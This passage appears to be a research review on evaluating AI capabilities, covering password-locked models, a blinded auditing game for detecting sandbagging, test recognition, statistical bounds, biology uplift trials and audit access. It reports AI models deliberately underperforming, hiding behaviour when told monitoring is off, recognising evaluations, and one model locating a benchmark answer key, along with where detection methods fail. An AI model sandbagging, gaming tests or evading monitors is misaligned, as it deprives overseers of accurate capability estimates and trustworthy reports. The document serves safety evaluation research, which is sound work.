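Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is the answer the model learns to give. Without the password, the model learns to imitate a weak model, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$, and with it, a strong one, $\pi_{\text{strong}}$. The researchers then try to recover the strong performance without using the password. If a locked model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it, and 50% after some treatment, the treatment has recovered three quarters of the hidden performance.

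"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" studied models with about 7 billion parameters that were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks were programming, competition maths, explaining mistakes in code, and the MMLU exam questions. Fine-tuning on correct solutions was the most effective way to recover the hidden performance. On the tasks with long answers, a single solution was often enough to recover most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because the letter of a correct option carries very little information and is easy to memorise.

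Fine-tuning a model on one area of maths also restored its ability in the others. It could even unlock abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. Fine-tuning was much less effective when the examples came from a kind of task that the researchers hadn't locked.

The quality of the solutions mattered a lot. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The limitation is serious for the most capable systems, since there may be nobody who can write a solution as good as the model's best.

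If evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can try reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempts 640 problems, and the researchers train it on the 64 best attempts and repeat. If 2% of the attempts are correct, the training set contains about 13 correct answers, or 20%, and the next round starts from a better model. At a success rate of 0.01%, about 94% of rounds would contain no correct answer for the model to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but it worked less well in maths, where the weak model was very bad at the problems.

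Later work also favours fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models whose hidden abilities reinforcement learning failed to recover, but training on worked examples quickly did. They also cite a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, which compared several techniques on password-locked models and found fine-tuning methods generally the most effective. Prompting recovered hidden knowledge fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only further training unlocked the models the team had made hardest to unlock.

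### The auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding abilities. A real evaluator doesn't know that, and may wrongly conclude that a model is sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published a blinded test, described by Taylor and colleagues. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

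The red team had password-locked two of the models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of 78 hacking challenges. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on one or more of the tasks, so that the underperformance was beyond doubt. The other three models were benign, meaning they weren't holding anything back. Baobab and Maple had harmless quirks: Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small public model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, padded with extra layers that did nothing.

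The other tasks were reasoning problems, programming, graduate-level science questions and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models, but it could compare each one with a weaker model that it knew was benign. Yew was a copy of this weaker model. To win, the blue team had to give both sandbagging models at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and the benign ones at most 50%, and support its accusations with understandable evidence.

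The blue team had done fairly well in a trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign ones.

The final game had two phases with the same five models, and the blue team didn't learn its results in between. In phase one it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but it couldn't train the models. In phase two it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct solutions per task. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

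| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. That was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning scores, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. The team also wrote that Cedar, which it had misclassified, was the only model anyone should deploy.

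In phase two, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct solution produced large gains on several tasks, which revealed that it was hiding abilities. Maple showed no such pattern, so the team lowered its estimate of the probability that Maple was hiding abilities. But the team also stopped suspecting Oak, because it hadn't had time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, and training on other tasks had no effect on Oak's hacking score. The team never trained Yew.

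The team got fewer models right than the two and a half that coin tosses would average, but this doesn't show that its methods are worse than guessing. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, which probably led the team to exaggerate. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, and its score rose by about 35 points. With more time, the team would probably have recognized that Oak was hiding abilities and Yew wasn't. Five models and one team are also far too few to estimate how often evaluators would go wrong in general.

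### What each method caught and falsely flagged

Transcripts can give good evidence of sandbagging when a model makes mistakes that look deliberate, as in the trial game, but a clean transcript is only weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. In the final game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, even with software agents that compared its transcripts with those of the trusted model. The same agents found many reasons to suspect the benign models. One flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to half. The team was also suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although Yew was a copy of the trusted model. The team had expected a more capable model and mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for pretence.

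The team's predictions were even less accurate when it changed the prompt. In addition to worked examples, it tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, because it expected that an irrelevant prompt wouldn't help a benign model. Some benign models improved anyway, and by more than Cedar did. Each model responded to different prompts, so the team could learn little from the trusted model about how large an improvement should count as suspicious.

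A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The blue team trained its probes on activations from true and false statements after telling the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings for deception on Cedar across many tasks. Later checks showed that these readings fell when Cedar received its password, which is good evidence that the probes had detected something real. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they failed on Oak. Maple looked deceptive when compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger one. The probes were probably the best evidence available in phase one, but the team couldn't tell which readings to trust and mostly ignored them.

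Another method is to add noise, meaning small random changes to the model's parameters. The noise might disrupt whatever makes a model underperform before it damages the skill itself, so a sandbagging model could improve while a benign one gets worse. The researchers tested this on Cedar and Oak after the game. They divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the original accuracy. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well, with a lot of overlap. Picking the best of several noise levels also tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance. Noise roughly doubled the scores of models that the researchers had only instructed to underperform, so the method may work better on sandbagging that comes from a prompt than from training.

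Niyigaba and colleagues make a more targeted change by switching off specific attention heads. They gave four open models the same MMLU questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a prompt that gave them an incentive to answer wrongly. They then switched off some of the heads whose activity had become less connected to that of related heads under the second prompt. This recovered part of the hidden accuracy in all four models and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.25 points. It worked better than switching off the same number of random heads. However, the researchers needed activations from both conditions to find the heads, and an evaluator with a suspect model may not have any answers that are certainly its best.

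Fine-tuning on a correct solution to the task itself worked best in the game. Cedar, trained instead on one science question, improved by 17 points on hacking and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak, trained on a reasoning problem, improved by 7 points on reasoning and not at all on hacking. Training the models not to refuse didn't bring out the hidden abilities of either, although it had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies, often with training data closer to the test. Evaluators therefore can't rule out sandbagging on other tasks by training a model on one convenient task.

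### Why removing underperformance is easier than proving it

One correct solution to the task brought both sandbagging models up to at least the level they reached with their passwords. It also raised the scores of some benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

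These extra gains mostly don't matter to someone who wants to know what a model can do. If training on one solution raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, then 60% is closer to its capability, and evaluators can use that score without knowing whether the model had been sandbagging or just hadn't understood what the task required. But if the training supplies the answer, as in noughts and crosses, the new score is weak evidence of skill.

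Score gains in benign models are false alarms for someone who wants to prove sandbagging. In an invented example, 5% of models sandbag, and training on one solution raises the score by at least 10 points in 95% of those models and 30% of benign ones. Only 14% of the models with such a rise would be sandbagging. Someone who only wants to remove sandbagging doesn't need to tell the two groups apart, as long as no model is left performing below its ability.

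The size of the gain also isn't a reliable measure of hidden ability. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points after training but by only 13 when given its password, so most of the gain from training came from something other than removing the lock. An evaluator who treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers concentrate on removing possible sandbagging by training models on the tasks they test. This is sensible for estimating capability, but developers still need detection to tell whether a model hid an ability or only needed a clearer example. Needing a clearer example is a minor technical problem, but a model that hid an ability may also behave differently in other situations, including ones where nobody can check its work.

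### Do frontier models recognise tests, and does it matter?

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by AISI and the research programme LASR Labs, measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or was an assessment. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

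Each result is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model did best.

These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations are another source of error, because all the models judged transcripts written by some Claude models to be more realistic than the other transcripts.

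Models rarely mention that they suspect a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models did so in under 5% of their reasoning transcripts in every condition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 9% for one evaluation from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports the model's safety tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues note, citing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The rate at which models mention a test is therefore only a minimum for how often they recognise one.

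There is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its results, at least in tests of behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly in almost all models. Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to make it less likely to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. Li and colleagues cite similar evidence from the Opus 4.7 system card.

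Other studies disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it says it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had little effect on benchmark behaviour in open models. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. The results may differ partly because awareness is measured by what the model says. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what a model learns about evaluations in training can make it behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. The effect also depends on the model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan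 and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This was probably the right decision, since a model's good behaviour in a test it recognises may not show how it will behave in use.

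Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models tend to behave rather than what they can do. Recognising an ability test can also raise a model's score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found the answer key. The evidence that models recognise tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that released models deliberately fail them.

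### Would real sandbagging be harder to unlock?

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the main doubt about the encouraging fine-tuning results, which is that they come from models that researchers made to underperform. A password-locked model may follow the very simple rule of answering badly unless the password is there. A model that underperforms because of its own objectives might do so for more complicated reasons, and might resist attempts to change it.

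Greenblatt and colleagues examined one part of this worry, that a lock added to a finished model might be unusually easy to remove because fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. They trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, and locked some of them from the start of training. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the amounts were still small. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment tested only the effect of when the lock was added. These models, too, had learned a fixed rule and had no objective to protect.

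Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a good test model must keep withholding its answers when evaluators try to get them, and must demonstrably still be able to give them. Otherwise, a treatment might succeed only because almost anything unlocks the model, or fail only because the model has lost the ability. They found that earlier kinds of test model could stop sandbagging even after training on unrelated data. They have released a test model that is considerably harder to unlock, which researchers can now use to test the optimistic results more rigorously.

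Natural cases would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, gave 13 open reasoning models tests that offered a chance to misbehave. None reliably concealed its behaviour. They either declined out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. So the researchers had to build their own examples, mostly by instructing models to pursue a hidden goal only when nobody was watching.

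The researchers then tried to reveal the hidden behaviour by changing what the models believed. In one test, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant whose customer asked about the drawbacks of a subscription. When an internal memo said that monitoring was off, the model hid the drawbacks only 11% of the time. It often disclosed them because it suspected a trap. After the team trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, it hid them 90% of the time. The training hardly changed the rate with monitoring on. A large difference like this is evidence that a model hides its behaviour, but the lack of one doesn't rule out hiding, because the model may not have believed the documents.

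Real sandbagging might in one respect be easier to catch than underperformance by a password-locked model. A password-locked model has already learned when to underperform, while a model without such a rule may have to work out during the test whether to hold back, on which tasks and by how much. As long as models reason about this in text that evaluators can read, that text could expose them. Taylor and colleagues see this as perhaps the best hope for detection, though it depends on the text reflecting what the model is doing.

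The other difficulty is that for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a perfect example for the model to imitate. Evaluators could still use reinforcement learning if they can judge the results. If they can't, they have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the effect carries over, an approach that failed with Oak.

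## Turning test results into a claim about what the system can or cannot do

Even if evaluators give a model good tools and enough compute and find no sign that it is holding back, they have only a score on a particular set of questions. Any claim about what the system can or cannot do goes beyond those questions.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. If a model gets a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

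$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval for its average over the whole pool is $s \pm 1.96\,SE$. A score of 61% on 71 tasks, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of 5.8 points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 72%.

Part of this error comes from the choice of questions, and part from the model's luck on each one. Repeated attempts reduce only the error from luck. In Miller's example, where the success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half. More attempts can never remove more than two thirds, so evaluators need more questions to reduce the variance further. They also can't treat five attempts at each of 71 tasks as 355 independent results.

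The formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the model's true success rate is certainly 100%. An exact calculation puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 83%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends exact or Bayesian methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It found that bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results, also does badly. When all 20 results are successes, every resample contains 20 successes, so the estimated error is again zero.

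### Related questions and paired comparisons

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the groups.

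If each source supplies $V$ questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (V-1)\rho.$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of each school maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score of a small Qwen model varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

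The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose software bugs come from 12 projects. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 for a typical system. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate only as precise as one from about 26 tasks chosen at random.

The standard remedy is to calculate the error from the differences between groups, but this works only with enough groups. When Qiu resampled whole projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Using the correlation from ten earlier systems' public results brought this back to about 95%. A developer can therefore use old results to plan a test of a new model, as long as the new model's errors cluster similarly.

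Comparing two models on the same questions brings a gain in precision. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the error cancels when the evaluator takes the difference on each question. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores, then

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Miller gives a hypothetical example of two models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 maths problems. If the correlation between their per-problem scores is $r = 0.5$, a paired comparison gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points for the difference. An unpaired comparison gives a wider interval of 0.6 to 4.4 points.

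The same two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. If the evaluator treats all 2,500 questions and both scores as independent, the second model's lead is between about 0.4 and 5.0 points, which looks like a real difference. If the evaluator pairs the models' scores on each question and groups the translations of each problem, the interval runs from 0.7 points behind to 6.1 points ahead, so the first model might be just as good.

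### When every attempt fails

Now suppose that a model fails 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task. The evaluators can ask how high the true success rate $p$ could be before 100 failures in a row became too unlikely. At the 95% level,

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%.$$

For $n$ failures, the upper bound is roughly $3/n$.

If the true success rate were at the 3% bound, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is again 5% by the same equation. The test therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did. To show with the same confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of any success, the evaluators would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

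The upper bound is higher than a best guess would be. Someone who initially considered every value of $p$ equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at about 50%. Transcripts can also justify a lower estimate, for example if the model never got past the first step.

The attempts have to be independent here too. If the evaluators make ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always fails or always succeeds at a given task, they have only ten independent results. The upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is then 26%.

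### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

A released model may answer billions of queries, so a harmful answer matters even if it appears only once in a million queries. By the $3/n$ rule, ruling out that rate would take about 3 million harmless answers in a row. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to forecast such risks from a few hundred queries.

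The researchers use the differences between queries in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a particular harmful answer, without waiting for the model to produce that answer.

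Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many kinds of data

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-d}$$

when $n$ is large. The researchers estimate the constants $c$ and $d$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extrapolate to a larger $n$.

In an invented example, $Q$ is one in a million at $n = 100$ and one in 10,000 at $n = 1{,}000$. The left-hand side has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, $Q$ will be about 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000. An attacker who found the worst of the 100,000 queries would need about 60 tries on average to get a harmful answer, compared with about 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

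The team generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and tested the queries on Claude models from 2024. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% over all combinations of test size and deployment size. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed were often far off. The forecasts overall were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries.

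Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, this is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

It can be high even if no single query is reliably dangerous.

These results are promising, but a developer can't yet rely on the method for a safety claim. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The test queries and the simulated deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The forecasts estimate how often a model will output information it contains, so a low forecast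 doesn't show that the information is absent.

### When the test itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that a pass means the model solved the problem and a fail means it didn't. But if the questions or answers were in the training data (contamination), the model may pass from memory. A grader with a wrong answer key or a badly written test can also reject correct work.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample wasn't random, but the faulty tasks, about 82 of them, still make up 16% of the total. A model that wrote only correct solutions might therefore score no more than about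 84%, and a much higher score could be a sign of memorisation rather than skill.

The first version of FrontierMath had errors in about 40% of its problems. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, which reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on that tier. With many wrong answers in the key, a model this good would have seemed to level off well below its ability.

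A developer shouldn't expect errors from contamination and faulty questions to cancel out, because they matter most for different claims. Contamination is the greater danger for a claim that a model can do something. Faulty questions matter more for a claim that it can't, because even a hundred failures on a task with a broken grader don't put an upper limit on the model's true success rate.

### From test scores to the laboratory

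A sound test may still not measure the ability that matters in practice. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results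 didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

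The trial was imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

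There were some signs that the models helped. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group ($p = 0.059$). The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

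The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone were often more accurate than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. Accuracy also depends on the test's format. In *LABBench2* (2026), models' accuracy on biology research tasks was 26% to 46% lower than on an earlier version, largely because the new tasks required open answers and work with files or search.

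The gap may exist because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from experience rather than from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date if bad advice was a large part of the problem.

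That reanalysis isn't a new trial, and there seems to be no published randomised trial of novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and cautions that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. For now, the laboratory trial supports the claim that access to mid-2025 models probably didn't multiply these novices' completion rate by more than about 2.6, but not the claim that models give novices no useful help.

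### The argument from inability

A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to combine this evidence into an argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes four steps. The developer chooses a measure of the risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the real risk. The developer then adds a safety margin to allow for imperfect elicitation.

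Here is an invented example. A company's rules require stronger safeguards if a model can complete 20% of a set of simulated network attacks. The model completes 4 of 100 independent ones, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 9% on its success rate. Better harnesses developed after release have doubled success rates on similar tasks, so the company doubles the bound to 18%. That supports the claim that the model is below the 20% threshold, but only narrowly, and a new harness that tripled the success rate could put it above.

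For failure on a proxy task to show that someone can't do the real task, the proxy has to be easier than the real task, or at least a necessary part of it. Hong and colleagues' trial was easier in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or combine the steps into one project. Failure under those conditions would be good evidence that the same people couldn't do the whole project alone. But a real attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, or choose a simpler route.

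The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment, which differ in how much they assume about the proxy. A relative assessment shows that a new model is weaker than one the developer already considers safe. This takes few resources, but it can miss a new ability that general benchmarks don't cover. A bottleneck assessment shows that the model can't supply a skill that an attacker needs, and it fails if the attacker can do without that skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience for this reason, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. A threat simulation tests a large part of the whole scenario, so it doesn't depend on identifying the right bottleneck. However, it takes the most resources and, as the laboratory trial shows, can easily end with too few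 successes to support a firm conclusion.

The upper bound also depends on testers matching the skills of likely misusers, as the EU code requires. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. But no such team can match the whole machine-learning research community. If the parameters are public or stolen, anyone can apply methods developed later to them. A developer that keeps control of the model can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond when the bound rises.

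A model may also do better in use than it did in the test, for instance because it sandbagged the test. Training the model on the task can rule this out only if the model underperforms on the training tasks too, the training rewards better performance, and there is enough training to change the model's behaviour. The first condition failed in the auditing game, where training on other tasks left Oak's hacking ability hidden.

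The second condition can fail if nobody can demonstrate or judge the model's best work. Human examples can also teach a model a method that doesn't suit it. On the RE-Bench research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse. Redwood Research also mentions models that might learn over weeks of use, and short training runs might never bring out that ability.

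Success on password-locked models doesn't show that a method would bring out an ability that nobody has yet seen a model display.

### Two judgments at a capability threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to make such judgments in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

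The August statement meant that OpenAI didn't have a strong enough argument that Astra lacked the ability, not that OpenAI had found the ability. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls. Tightening controls on this basis is sensible when a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary delay, and it lets a developer apply the strictest safeguards without first demonstrating a successful attack. The September designation went further by placing Astra at the Critical level instead of leaving the question open.

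Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In June, the company had also judged that Mythos 5, a stronger case, hadn't crossed CB-2, even though it wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible if the help falls short of what a novel weapon requires, but the conclusion then depends heavily on where experts draw that line.

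A claim that a model is below CB-2 is probably harder to defend than a similar claim about hacking. Evaluators can build a simulated network, let the model attack it and see whether the attack works. They can't safely build a novel weapon to test a design, and few people could judge the design on paper. Once a model reaches CB-1, its developer also loses the easiest argument for inability, which is that the model can't help even with known weapons. The developer then has to identify something else that a novel weapon requires and show that the model can't provide it.

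## Checks by outsiders and after release

A developer's claim about its own model is more credible if outsiders can check it. How much they can check depends on the access the developer grants. The check also has to cover the model people use, which may differ from the one the outsiders tested.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
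|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released system does, and how often its safeguards stop it | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Interface with safeguards off | What the model does without filters or trained refusals | Why it succeeded or failed |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model solved the task, cheated or wrote about holding back | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out an ability that prompts missed | What happens inside the model |
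| Weights (the parameters) | The model's internal computations, and its response to stronger attacks | How the developer trained it |
| Training records | Whether test questions were in the data, and what the developer's own tests found | How the model behaves now |

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

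An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate roughly how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a particular output, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. An auditor who can only query the model has to search mostly by trial and error, or borrow attacks computed on open models. Casper and colleagues also expect internal evidence to support stronger claims that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor checking whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics can only find examples of this by querying it. If a classifier applied to the model's activations couldn't identify which politics the user had mentioned, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't adapt to them than a failure to find examples.

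Internal access doesn't guarantee the right answer, though. The blue team in the auditing game had that access in phase one and still misjudged four of the five models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of interface access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The two positions are compatible, since interface access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

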